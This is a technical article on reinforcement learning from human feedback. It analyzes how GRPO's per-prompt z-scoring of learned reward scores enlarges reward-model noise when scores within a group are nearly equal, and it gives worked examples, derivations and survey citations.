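# Amplification of reward-model noise by per-prompt z-scoring

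## Learned rewards and advantages computed within one prompt

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model or an image generator to produce outputs that people prefer. Developers collect human judgments about pairs of outputs and train a separate network, the reward model, to predict those judgments by giving each output a single score. They then train the original model, called the policy, to produce outputs that score higher. In many current methods, the policy answers each prompt several times, and the training program converts the scores of those answers into z-scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. The division puts all prompts on a common scale, but when the scores for a prompt barely differ, it can also enlarge differences that come only from the reward model's errors.

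### Scores that come from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. The contractors said which clip was better, and a network learned a reward function from their answers. To connect scores with choices the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. For two responses a and b with scores r_a and r_b, it gives

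P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

Training adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. Christiano and colleagues compare the result to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other. The method was later used to train language models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the reward model's output is the log odds that human labelers would judge a summary to be the better one, and the policy is trained directly on that number.

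A reward gap of 3 between two responses means that a labeler would prefer the higher-scoring one with a probability of about 0.95. A gap of 1 gives about 0.73, a gap of 0.01 gives 0.5025, and a gap of 0 gives 0.5. Distinguishing 0.5025 from chance at two standard errors would take about 160,000 independent judgments of the same pair. By comparison, the reward model of InstructGPT, the system that set the standard RLHF recipe, was trained on about 33,000 prompts in total, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

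Responses to the same prompt also often have similar reward scores. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) sampled 600 responses per prompt from one 4-billion-parameter model, scored them with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and simulated preferences between pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula. Of 300,000 labels, 33.6% contradicted the order of the underlying scores. A score gap of roughly 0.7 in every pair would produce that rate.

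The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to both doesn't change the result. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the constant can differ between prompts. A reward model that gave every answer to one prompt five extra points would fit the preference data equally well. Average scores of 4 on one prompt and −2 on another are therefore little evidence of which prompt the policy handles better.

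The size of a reward gap is only slightly better grounded. In theory, a gap of 0.01 has a definite meaning, but a trained network's scores may not match it. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) treats the scale of a comparison-trained reward model as arbitrary. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) argue in *GOPO* that such models are more reliable about which response is better than about how much better it is.

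### One training step

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the best-known method that computes z-scores within a prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, introduced it, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes it as widely used for training reasoning models.

For one prompt, a step begins with the current policy generating a group of G responses. DeepSeekMath's G was 64; Choi and colleagues use 8. The reward model scores each response, giving r₁ to r_G. The training program then computes an advantage for each response, the number that says how strongly training should make that response more or less likely:

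Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / (σ + ε)

Here m is the mean of the group's scores and σ is their standard deviation. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero when all the scores are equal. Suppose four responses score 3.2, 2.4, 1.7 and 0.7. Their mean is 2.0 and their standard deviation is about 0.92, so the advantages are +1.31, +0.44, −0.33 and −1.41. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage.

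The program now updates the policy to raise the following quantity, averaged over tokens and responses:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) · A) − β · KL

The ratio ρ is a token's probability under the policy in training divided by its probability under the old policy that generated the response. Raising ρ above 1 increases the objective when the advantage is positive, and lowering it below 1 does so when the advantage is negative. With c = 0.2, the clip stops this gain once the token's probability has grown by 20% for a positive advantage or shrunk by 20% for a negative one. This limits how far a single set of samples can move the policy, but it does not limit the advantage itself. The clip also has no effect at the first update on a fresh set of samples, because ρ then equals 1. DeepSeekMath's training made only one update per set.

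The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, measures how far the policy's token probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the policy before reinforcement learning. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model; DeepSeekMath used 0.04. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which GRPO builds on, conventionally subtracts the penalty from the reward. GRPO keeps the penalty out of the reward, so it doesn't affect the group's mean or spread. Some later recipes, including *AgentMath* (2025), omit the penalty to encourage exploration.

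### Why subtract, and why divide

Few people dispute subtracting the mean. All four scores in the example are positive, so training on the raw scores would push up every response, including the worst, and only the differences between the pushes would be useful. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the response leaves the expected gradient (the average direction of the update) unchanged and makes individual updates less erratic. A group mean depends slightly on each response because it includes that response's own score. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that this is harmless because the result is exactly (G − 1)/G times the result of using the mean of the other responses, and the learning rate absorbs that constant.

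Using the group mean as the baseline also saves compute. PPO gets its baseline from a second network, typically about as large as the policy, which has to be trained alongside it, while GRPO computes its baseline from scores it already has. Subtracting the mean removes the prompt-specific constant that preference data leave undetermined, which fits the argument in DeepSeekMath that group-relative scoring suits reward models trained on comparisons within one question. This is a good argument for subtracting the mean, but it does not justify dividing by the standard deviation.

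The reasons for dividing by the standard deviation are mostly practical and predate GRPO. Christiano and colleagues normalized their learned rewards to zero mean and constant standard deviation. Because deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to reward scale, the 2018 Atari work rescaled its learned rewards to a standard deviation of 0.05, a value found by trial and error. But it computed one standard deviation over all the annotated clips, rather than one for each situation.

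Before GRPO, researchers were already normalizing rewards per prompt to train image generators. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced DDPO, which keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the reward for each prompt. This works when training repeats the same few hundred prompts. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) used millions of prompts, too many to track individually, so it normalized with the mean and variance of each training batch. An ablation in *PRDP* (2024) suggested that this substitute could destabilize training, since DDPO with 45 prompts became unstable without its per-prompt statistics. The ablation replaced the per-prompt mean and standard deviation together, so it cannot show that dividing by the standard deviation was what helped.

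GRPO samples a whole group for each prompt at once, so it doesn't need records of past rewards. But it estimates the standard deviation from G rewards, sometimes only eight, whereas DDPO could pool the rewards from every earlier visit to the prompt.

Dividing by the standard deviation keeps update sizes similar across prompts. Without it, a prompt whose scores run from −10 to 10 would produce far larger updates than one whose scores run from −1 to 1, perhaps only because of a quirk of the reward model. The trainer also doesn't need to retune β for each reward model. With raw scores, a reward model whose outputs were ten times larger would make the KL penalty ten times weaker relative to the reward. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) report accidentally cancelling a bonus through this division. They trained AI judges with GRPO, giving a reward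 of 1 for a correct verdict and doubling it when the judge's majority verdicts were right with the two candidate texts in either order. The bonus multiplied every correct reward in a group by the same factor, so the division removed it, apart from a tiny effect due to ε, and the bonus taught the judges nothing.

Dividing by σ multiplies a prompt's whole contribution to the gradient by 1/σ. Bay and Yearick identify this as the only step in computing the advantage that changes the training objective.

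### Proxy and gold

A response with a higher reward-model score is not always better. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this gap with a setup that many researchers have since copied. Human labels are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized against a proxy, either by training a policy with PPO or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In this step they used the gold score only to evaluate the results.

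The proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, a decline known as overoptimization. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed d(α − βd) under best-of-n and d(α − β log d) under reinforcement learning, where α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the KL penalty's coefficient). The gold score therefore peaks at d = α/(2β) under best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) under reinforcement learning. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores. The KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve but did not raise the gold score at a given d, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their settings.

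They also worked out that if the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gold score still rises with the proxy, only more slowly. So this kind of noise alone can't explain the decline they observed. An imperfect proxy also doesn't always produce a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that is wrong by a constant still ranks responses correctly.

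Gao's experiments used models of the GPT-3 generation, but the same pattern appears in a newer model. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, using GRPO with z-scored advantages and 16 responses per prompt. A weaker AI judge supplied the reward, or proxy score, by checking answers against a list of criteria, and a stronger one supplied the gold score. On a set of hard medical questions, the two scores rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600 the proxy score had reached 72% and the gap between the two had widened from 29 points to 44. On research questions, the gold score dropped 22 points from its peak. The gold judge is itself a model and can err, so Yang and colleagues base their argument on the divergence of the two curves, not on the size of the gap.

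All of their runs used the division, so they do not show that it caused the trouble. Overoptimization also occurs without z-scoring. Gao's policies overoptimized under PPO, and Raychev and colleagues saw a decline under online DPO, which learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses and computes no advantages. One policy's gold rating peaked at 803 Elo points and fell to 501 by step 460. Whether z-scoring makes overoptimization worse is still an open question, and more data will not quickly make it irrelevant. Aouad and colleagues found that the best achievable gold gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that rises by only 40% between 600 comparisons and 300,000.

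GRPO's best-known successes used an automatic checker that marks each answer 1 or 0. In a group of eight answers, the smallest nonzero σ is then 0.33, which occurs when, for example, only one answer is right. Scores from a learned reward model have no such minimum. Eight competent answers to an easy prompt may all score within 0.01 of one another. At that gap, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the higher-scoring answer barely more than a 50% chance of being preferred, but the training program will still divide by the group's σ.

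## What division by the standard deviation does to nearly equal scores

*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two invented groups of four images. The scores are CLIPScores, which rate how well an image matches its text prompt. The first group scores 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390, and the second scores 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369.

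The first group's mean is 0.375, so its deviations are −0.015, −0.005, 0.005 and 0.015. Their squares average 0.000125, which makes σ = 0.01118, and dividing the deviations by σ gives −1.342, −0.447, 0.447 and 1.342. In the second group the mean is 0.3675, and the deviations and σ (0.001118) are all ten times smaller, so dividing gives the same four values. Training will therefore push as hard towards an image that scored 0.001 above the next best as towards one that scored 0.01 above it.

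Sun and colleagues suspect that gaps like those in the first group reflect real differences and that gaps like those in the second may be due to chance. How large a CLIPScore gap must be to reflect a real difference has to be tested empirically, because it can't be determined from the z-scores. Groups with nearly equal scores are common. Sun and colleagues show examples in which CLIP and HPS-v2.1, a reward model for human preferences between images, give very similar scores to images made from the same prompt. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), another paper on image generators, calls the large advantages from such groups "illusory". *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that very small gaps between Bradley–Terry scores also turn into advantages of around one in language models.

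### Shifts, scales and pairs

The two groups give the same answer because one is a rescaled copy of the other: multiply the first group's scores by 0.1, add 0.33, and the result is the second group. In general, replacing every score r with ar + b, where a is positive, changes the mean from m to am + b and the standard deviation from σ to aσ. The new z-score is

(ar + b − am − b) / (aσ) = (r − m) / σ

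so neither a nor b has any effect.

Losing b does little harm when the reward comes from a preference-trained model, because the model's average level on each prompt means little. Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) object in *MDP-GRPO* that a group of uniformly good responses and a group of uniformly bad ones can receive identical advantages. This discards useful information in their setting, where the reward is the share of a prompt's instructions that a response obeyed.

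Losing the scale a is more serious. If all of a group's scores shrink by a factor of ten, a gap of 3 becomes 0.3 and the Bradley–Terry probability of preferring the higher-scoring response drops from 95% to 57%, but the z-scored advantages do not change.

The loss of *a* also cancelled Raychev and colleagues' bonus for their AI judges. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *ViRA*, where they trained image-reading agents on sets of near-identical photos. They wanted to give more weight to an answer when the agent also got the other photos in its set right, so they divided by one number for the whole batch instead of each group's σ. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a bonus that did go through the per-group division, a small extra reward given to language-model agents at every step. When its coefficient was varied over a tenfold range, the largest advantages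 were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, with no trend, and training collapsed at all three settings. The cancellation is exact only when the extra reward is the only thing that differs within the group. If every attempt at a hard task fails, for example, the task's own reward is the same for all of them, and a bonus meant as a minor hint accounts for all the variation in their scores.

Unless the scores are all tied, the squared advantages in a group of G responses add up to Σ(rᵢ − m)²/σ² = Gσ²/σ² = G, however close the scores are. The advantages also add up to zero, so if one response has advantage A, the others must sum to −A. Their squares then add up to at least A²/(G − 1), which is the total when they are all equal. So A² + A²/(G − 1) cannot exceed G, and A cannot exceed √(G − 1). The limit is 2.65 for 8 responses, 3.32 for 12 and 7.94 for 64.

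Some programs divide the sum of squared deviations by G − 1 instead of G to compute the standard deviation. The squared advantages then total G − 1, and the limit becomes (G − 1)/√G, or 2.47 for 8 responses. Both CLIPScore groups would have advantages of −1.162, −0.387, 0.387 and 1.162. The choice changes every group of a given size by the same factor, so it doesn't affect how flat groups compare with others.

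With two responses, z-scoring preserves only which one scored higher. If their scores differ by d, the deviations are +d/2 and −d/2, and σ is |d|/2, so the advantages are +1 and −1 for any nonzero d. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) makes this point and adds that in larger groups the division distorts training in a less regular way. In an example with a bonus for diverse answers, the division shifted the mix of answers on which training should settle by up to 0.19, and the shift did not change steadily with group size. These predictions were calculated numerically, and 9-billion-parameter models trained with groups of four and eight landed within 0.01 of them.

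### The factor 1/σ

To see what the division does to an update, write sᵢ for the gradient of the log-probability of response i, which is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make that response more likely. At the first update on a fresh set of samples, leaving the KL penalty aside, one prompt contributes

(1/G) Σ Aᵢsᵢ = (1/σ) · (1/G) Σ (rᵢ − m)sᵢ

Subtracting the mean alone would give the sum on the right. The factor in front is about 89 for the wide CLIPScore group and 894 for the narrow one.

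If every group had the same factor, adjusting the learning rate could compensate for it. Because the factor differs between groups, it changes each prompt's share of the update. In a batch containing only the two CLIPScore groups, the narrow group would account for about 1% of the total squared advantage with mean subtraction alone, and half with division by the standard deviation as well.

*Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on training models to plan safe trajectories, describes 1/σ as a hidden weight on each group. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, σ is at most 0.5, so the weight is at least 2 and has no upper limit. In that project, groups with unsafe trajectories had more varied rewards than safe groups, so GRPO gave less weight to the prompts where safety was at stake, the opposite of what the designers wanted. Even when the reward model isn't noisy, prompts on which the policy's responses differ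 a lot in reward lose influence to prompts on which they differ little.

Sun and colleagues prove that the expected z-scored advantage is a biased estimate of the true advantage because it carries the factor 1/(σ + ε). Their proof treats σ as a constant. To support this, they calculate that for normally distributed scores, a standard deviation estimated from eight responses is only 3.5% too low on average. But individual estimates are typically off by about a quarter of the true value. The estimated spread of a prompt's scores can therefore change between training steps even when the true spread hasn't, and the prompt's weight changes with it.

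A small σ also makes the advantages sensitive to small changes in the scores. If the reward model had scored the third image in each CLIPScore group 0.001 higher, that image's advantage would have risen from 0.447 to 0.509 in the wide group and to 0.962 in the narrow group, where it would have tied with the best image. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026), which concerns training one model to imitate another, proves more generally that a small score change of fixed size causes a larger change in the z-scores as σ shrinks.

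### What ε does

Adding the constant ε to the denominator does little to prevent this. It multiplies every advantage in the group by σ/(σ + ε), which falls to one half only when σ is as small as ε. With ε = 0.0001, a common setting, the narrow CLIPScore group's denominator rises from 0.001118 to 0.001218, and its top advantage falls from 1.342 to 1.23. The wide group's top advantage falls to 1.33.

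Unlike σ, ε does not change when the scores change scale, so the same setting can have almost no effect with one reward model and a large effect with another. Its position in the formula also matters. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds the constant to the variance before taking the square root, so 0.0001 acts like a lower limit of 0.01 on the denominator. The table gives the top advantage for the same groups under both versions.

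| Scores | No constant | 0.0001 added to σ | 0.0001 added to σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide group | 1.342 | 1.330 | 1.000 |
| Narrow group | 1.342 | 1.232 | 0.149 |
| Narrow group, scores × 100 | 1.342 | 1.340 | 1.336 |
| Narrow group, scores ÷ 100 | 1.342 | 0.135 | 0.0015 |

A score of 0.366 can just as well be written as 36.6, and multiplying the scores by 100 makes ε irrelevant in both versions. Someone who reads "ε = 0.0001" in a recipe therefore can't tell how much it damps flat groups without knowing the units of the reward and where ε enters the formula. Some researchers deliberately use much larger floors, but such a floor is a remedy that has to be tuned rather than a numerical safeguard.

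If all the scores are exactly equal, the numerator is zero and any positive ε gives advantages of zero. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues warn that as σ approaches zero, the advantage may depend on ε alone. This is a fair description of nearly tied groups with σ far below ε, because their advantages are close to (r − m)/ε and so are scaled by ε instead of the group's own spread.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

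When an automatic checker scores each answer 1 or 0, a group of G answers with k right ones has σ = √(k(G − k))/G. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, give the advantages that follow:

- right answer: √((G − k)/k)
- wrong answer: −√(k/(G − k))

In a group of eight with one right answer, the right answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. With four right and four wrong, the advantages are +1 and −1. The factor 1/σ ranges only from 2, in an evenly split group, to 3.02, in a group with a single right or a single wrong answer.

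Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, bound this effect for right-or-wrong rewards. They divide by G − 1 when computing the standard deviation, which then lies between 0.354 and 0.535 for mixed groups of eight. They show that dividing by it differs from dividing by a constant by a factor of at most 1.51. The bound is G/(2√(G − 1)), which increases with group size and is about 4 for the 64 responses per prompt in DeepSeekMath. That is still modest next to the factor of 10 between the two CLIPScore groups.

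Graded rewards can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. Suppose seven of eight responses tie and the eighth beats them by δ. The eighth is 7δ/8 above the mean, the others are δ/8 below it, and the standard deviation, computed with a divisor of G − 1 = 7, is δ/√8. The eighth response therefore gets an advantage of 7/√8 = 2.47 and the others get −1/√8 = −0.35. Because δ cancels, these are the same advantages that one right answer among seven wrong ones would produce. Li, Jiang and colleagues ran into this problem while training a recommender on the share of people who had suggested each title. A title named by one person in 40 could earn the same advantage as a title named by all 40.

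Bay and Yearick show that with right-or-wrong rewards, one prompt's update equals σ times the difference between the mean gradient of the right answers and the mean gradient of the wrong ones. The update is zero when the answers are all right or all wrong. If the policy answers correctly with probability p and its G answers are independent, this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. A policy that solves a problem 95% of the time gets all eight attempts right about 66% of the time, and in those steps the problem contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of all-right or all-wrong groups at 44%.

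When all eight responses to a prompt are correct, a checker scores each one 1, and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. A learned reward model gives them slightly different scores, and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages whose squares sum to 8. Prompts that the policy already handles well, where it has the least left to learn, therefore still contribute at full strength.

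Zero advantages can also do harm, because the KL penalty still applies. Fatemi and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems it could not solve. Every response in every group was wrong, and the model quickly began writing answers of fewer than 80 tokens, probably because short answers incur a smaller penalty. On eight easier problems, progress stopped once the model could solve all of them. Exact ties are therefore not ideal, but the harm in these two runs came from the penalty acting with no reward signal against it. In a group with nearly equal scores, there is a reward signal, but it may point in any direction.

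### One extreme score

The opposite of a flat group is a group with one score far from all the others. Li, Tian and colleagues work out what happens when an increasing amount Δ is added to one of G scores. The mean moves by Δ/G, while σ approaches |Δ|√(G − 1)/G. For a large positive Δ, the outlier's advantage therefore approaches √(G − 1), the limit derived above, and the other advantages approach −1/√(G − 1). The advantages of any two of the other responses differ by their score difference divided by σ, so this gap shrinks towards zero.

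Suppose a reward model scores seven responses 1.0, 1.1 and so on up to 1.6, and mistakenly scores an eighth 10. The eighth gets an advantage of 2.64, just under the limit of 2.65, and the other seven get advantages between −0.48 and −0.27. The best and worst of the seven are then 0.21 apart, whereas they would have been 3.21 apart if the eighth had scored 1.3. Because all seven advantages are negative, training makes even the best of these responses less likely.

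The limit prevents one absurd score from producing an arbitrarily large update. If we only subtracted the mean, the outlier's advantage would be 7.6, and it would keep growing with the score. But with the division, an advantage of about 2.65 can come from a lead of 8 points over similar responses or from a lead of a thousandth of a point over seven tied ones, and both have the same effect on the policy update.

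Replacing the mean with a more robust centre, such as a median, does not solve the problem. Li, Tian and colleagues prove that the outlier's advantage again becomes unlimited if the denominator stays moderate, and that the differences among the other responses again vanish if the denominator grows enough to limit that advantage. Their method first passes each deviation through a function that levels off at a fixed maximum, then computes the scale.

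## How much of a normalized advantage is noise

The harm from dividing nearly tied scores by σ depends on whether their small differences come from the responses or from the reward model's errors.

### Noise and bias in a fixed reward model

A reward model is usually a fixed network, so it gives the same text the same score, with the same error, every time. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a score as a linear function of a response's true quality plus an error. The paper points out that this error is a function of the prompt and the response, and that a policy could learn it. It can still treat the error as random because the policy samples its responses, so which errors appear in a group depends on chance.

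The reward model's error is noise if the responses it overrates for one prompt have nothing in common with those it overrates for the next. Updates from different prompts then push the policy in unrelated directions and largely cancel. If the reward model overrates a recurring feature, such as length, the error is bias, and the updates add up because the policy can produce that feature on every prompt. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) prove in *RAGEN-2*, a study of instability in training language-model agents, that independent random updates with mean zero move a policy a typical distance that grows with the square root of their number. After 10,000 such updates, the policy has typically moved about 100 times as far as one update would take it, whereas 10,000 equal updates in one direction would move it 10,000 times as far.

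The distinction between noise and bias is less clear for a fixed network than for a thermometer, because the network makes the same error each time it scores the same answer. If training returns to the same prompt and the policy writes the same overrated answer, that answer gets the same undeserved bonus again.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, measured such errors in AI judges, which are language models prompted to give scores. They started with 60 travel plans, each for a group of two to eight people with different wishes, and made 55 variants of each plan that kept its content and quality. Three judges scored the variants at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness from a model's output. Gemini-3-Flash always gave an unchanged plan the same score, but the variance of its scores across the variants reached 1.72, a standard deviation of about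 1.3 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores varied even when the plan was unchanged.

Some of this error looks more like bias than noise. As the number of travellers grew, the variance from reordering the travellers in a plan or moving its evidence increased most, while the variance from simple formatting changes hardly increased. If one ordering reliably earned a higher score, a policy could learn to use it.

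### Accuracy on close pairs

Reward models often disagree with people even when people have a clear preference. *DualEval* (2026) compares two reward models with human votes on pairs of answers, leaving out ties. The public model picked the answer people preferred in 57% of coding pairs and 71% of mathematics pairs, and the proprietary one did so in 74% and 88%. Leaving out ties probably removed many of the closest pairs, which matter most for flat groups.

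*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy by score gap for reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained on users' reactions in real chatbot conversations. The scores run from 1 to 4. On a standard benchmark, the two models ranked 77% and 78% of pairs correctly. About half of the pairs had a score gap above 0.2, and accuracy on those was 87%, which implies 67–70% on the rest. Among these closer pairs, accuracy should fall towards 50% as the gap approaches zero.

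The size of a score gap predicts reliability better for some reward models than for others. Peng and colleagues fitted a curve that converts score gaps into confidence. This confidence differed from actual accuracy by an average of 2.8 percentage points for their model and 8.8 for ArmoRM, an earlier reward model.

Peng and colleagues sorted pairs by the reward model's own scores, whereas *From Scores to Preferences* (2025) sorts pairs of speech recordings by the difference in their average human ratings. On the closest pairs, even the best model that outputs a single score was wrong at least 40% of the time, and errors became much rarer as the rating gap widened. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) gives a reason: a moderate estimation error can reverse a small gap but not a large one. In its experiments, spacing the true scores evenly without changing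 their order made them easier to learn, especially for the closest pairs. This benefit shrank with more preference data.

A reward model can also misrank responses whose scores are far apart. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a comparison model ranked 433 pairs wrongly, with an average score gap of 3.83. If the scores are log odds, that gap means 98% confidence in the worse response under the Bradley–Terry formula. Training on graded judgments cut the errors to 282 and their average gap to 0.50, though the gap may have shrunk partly because the scale of the scores changed. A large spread within a group therefore does not guarantee that its advantages are right.

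Reward models also score equally good responses differently. Viswanathan and colleagues give the example of a prompt asking for the name of a 2019 Wimbledon winner. The reward model Skywork V1 scored Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, at −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, at −19.3. It scored Jack Sock, who won nothing that year, at −18.8. One correct answer therefore scored 18 points below the other and 0.5 points below a wrong answer.

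They then tested four widely used reward models on prompts with several right answers and several wrong ones. The models scored a right answer clearly above a wrong one in 93–99% of pairs, but gave two equally good answers nearly the same score (within about a tenth of the spread of scores for that prompt) in only 35–45% of pairs. The test treats all wrong answers as equally bad, so some of the differences it counts as errors may be justified.

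The prompts came from *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark that also checks whether the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the range of scores among the right ones. According to Viswanathan and colleagues, Skywork V1 passed this check on 52% of prompts, Skywork V2 on 46%, GRM on 44% and ArmoRM on 21%. On the other prompts, if a policy already answers correctly, the scores of its right answers would differ by more than the gap between right and wrong answers.

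Noise can make up much of a normalized advantage even when the reward model is highly accurate. Viswanathan and colleagues analyze a reward model whose errors are always smaller than half the score gap between adjacent quality levels, so it never ranks a worse response above a better one. But if the errors are spread evenly over that range, the scores of two equally good responses differ by less than a tenth of that gap only 19% of the time.

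All these figures come from fixed benchmarks. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that they can mislead, because in training the reward model scores only the current policy's own outputs. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), reward models with higher accuracy on RewardBench 2 tended to improve the policy less, while accuracy on examples from the training prompts predicted improvement much better. Z-scoring is therefore affected by the reward model's error on several responses from one policy to the same prompt, which are often more alike than a benchmark's pairs.

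### Signal and noise in one group

Let r = f + e be a response's score, where f is its true utility on the reward model's scale and e is the reward model's error. I assume that, among the policy's responses to one prompt, e is independent of f and has standard deviation τ. An error shared by all the responses doesn't contribute to τ, because subtracting the mean removes it.

The variance of the scores is Var f + τ², and the covariance of r with f is Var f. The correlation between them is therefore

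Var f / √(Var f · (Var f + τ²)) = √(Var f / (Var f + τ²))

Within a group, the z-scored advantage is (r − m)/σ, a linear function of r with a positive slope, so it has the same correlation with f as r does. The formula gives the correlation over all the policy's possible responses to a prompt, and the correlation in any one group of eight will vary around that value.

If τ = 0.005, then on a prompt where true utility has a standard deviation of 0.01, the correlation is √(0.0001/0.000125), or 0.89. On a prompt where the standard deviation is 0.001, it is 0.20. The squared advantages add up to G in both groups, but noise accounts for 96% of that total in the second group.

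| With τ = 0.005 | True standard deviation 0.01 | True standard deviation 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical standard deviation of the scores | 0.0112 | 0.0051 |
| Correlation of advantage with true utility | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| Share of squared advantage due to noise | 20% | 96% |
| Chance that the scores order a random pair correctly | 85% | 56% |
| Chance of the right sign for a response one true standard deviation from the mean (G = 8) | 98% | 58% |

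The chance in the second row from the bottom is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation, assuming f and e are normally distributed. For a pair with a known true gap d, the difference between the two errors has standard deviation τ√2, so noise reverses the order with probability Φ(−d/(τ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That probability is about 8% for a gap of 0.01 and 44% for a gap of 0.001. The 44% is close to the error rates on the most similar speech recordings.

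The formula for a random pair also gives the correlation when the accuracy is known. An accuracy of 57%, like that of the public reward model on coding pairs, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.23, and 88% corresponds to about 0.92. These values are rough because human votes contain errors and people often vote on answers from two different models, which may differ more than two samples from one policy.

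The last row of the table uses a result from Zheng and colleagues about the sign of an advantage. The error in a response's deviation from the group mean is its own error minus the average error, which has variance τ²(1 − 1/G). If the response's true utility is one standard deviation from the mean, its advantage has the right sign with probability

Φ(√SNR / √(1 − 1/G)), where SNR = Var f / τ²

A bigger group doesn't raise this probability. With SNR = 0.04, it is 58% for groups of both 8 and 64 responses, because sampling more responses doesn't reduce the error in each one's score. Zheng and colleagues suggest estimating τ from the spread of scores across rewrites of one response, because the rewrites all have the same true quality.

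Noise also widens the spread of the scores, so σ will rarely be much smaller than τ if the errors are independent. With a true standard deviation of 0.001 and τ = 0.005, four scores as close together as the narrow CLIPScore group (σ = 0.0011) would occur only about 2% of the time. Such a group suggests that τ is smaller for this prompt, perhaps because the images are so similar that they share most of their error. A larger σ, such as 0.0112, could be mostly signal or entirely noise. Deciding how much of an advantage to trust therefore requires some estimate of τ as well as σ.

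### The variance of the update

Each response's advantage may be unreliable, but an update averages over many responses, and noise shrinks in an average. Wang and colleagues derive a lower limit on how much is left. Let ĝ be the gradient estimated from K responses to one prompt, g its expected value, s the gradient of a response's log-probability, and V the variance of the reward for that prompt. After division by the standard deviation √V,

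E‖ĝ − g‖² ≥ (1/K) · (τ²/V) · E‖s‖²

The estimate varies because the policy samples different responses and because the rewards are noisy. In Wang and colleagues' set-up, the two sources are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and the reward-noise part alone is a lower limit on the total. Dividing every advantage by √V divides both the variance and this limit by V. If τ stays fixed while the rewards for a prompt move closer together, the limit grows as 1/V, or roughly 1/σ².

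The bound assumes that the noise has mean zero for any given text and the same variance for every response to a prompt. It also uses the true mean and variance of the reward instead of estimates from the group. Wang and colleagues note that the bound is uninformative when the noise variance is zero. If "noise" means variation between repeated scorings, this includes any reward model that always gives the same text the same score. To apply the argument to such a model, we have to treat its errors as random across the sampled responses and unrelated to s. A bias violates the second condition and changes g itself.

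The growth is also bounded, because V = Var f + τ² includes the noise and τ²/V therefore can't exceed 1. The ratio is 0.20 and 0.96 in the two groups above, so the limit is nearly five times higher for the group with small true differences. It would rise only another 4% if those differences vanished.

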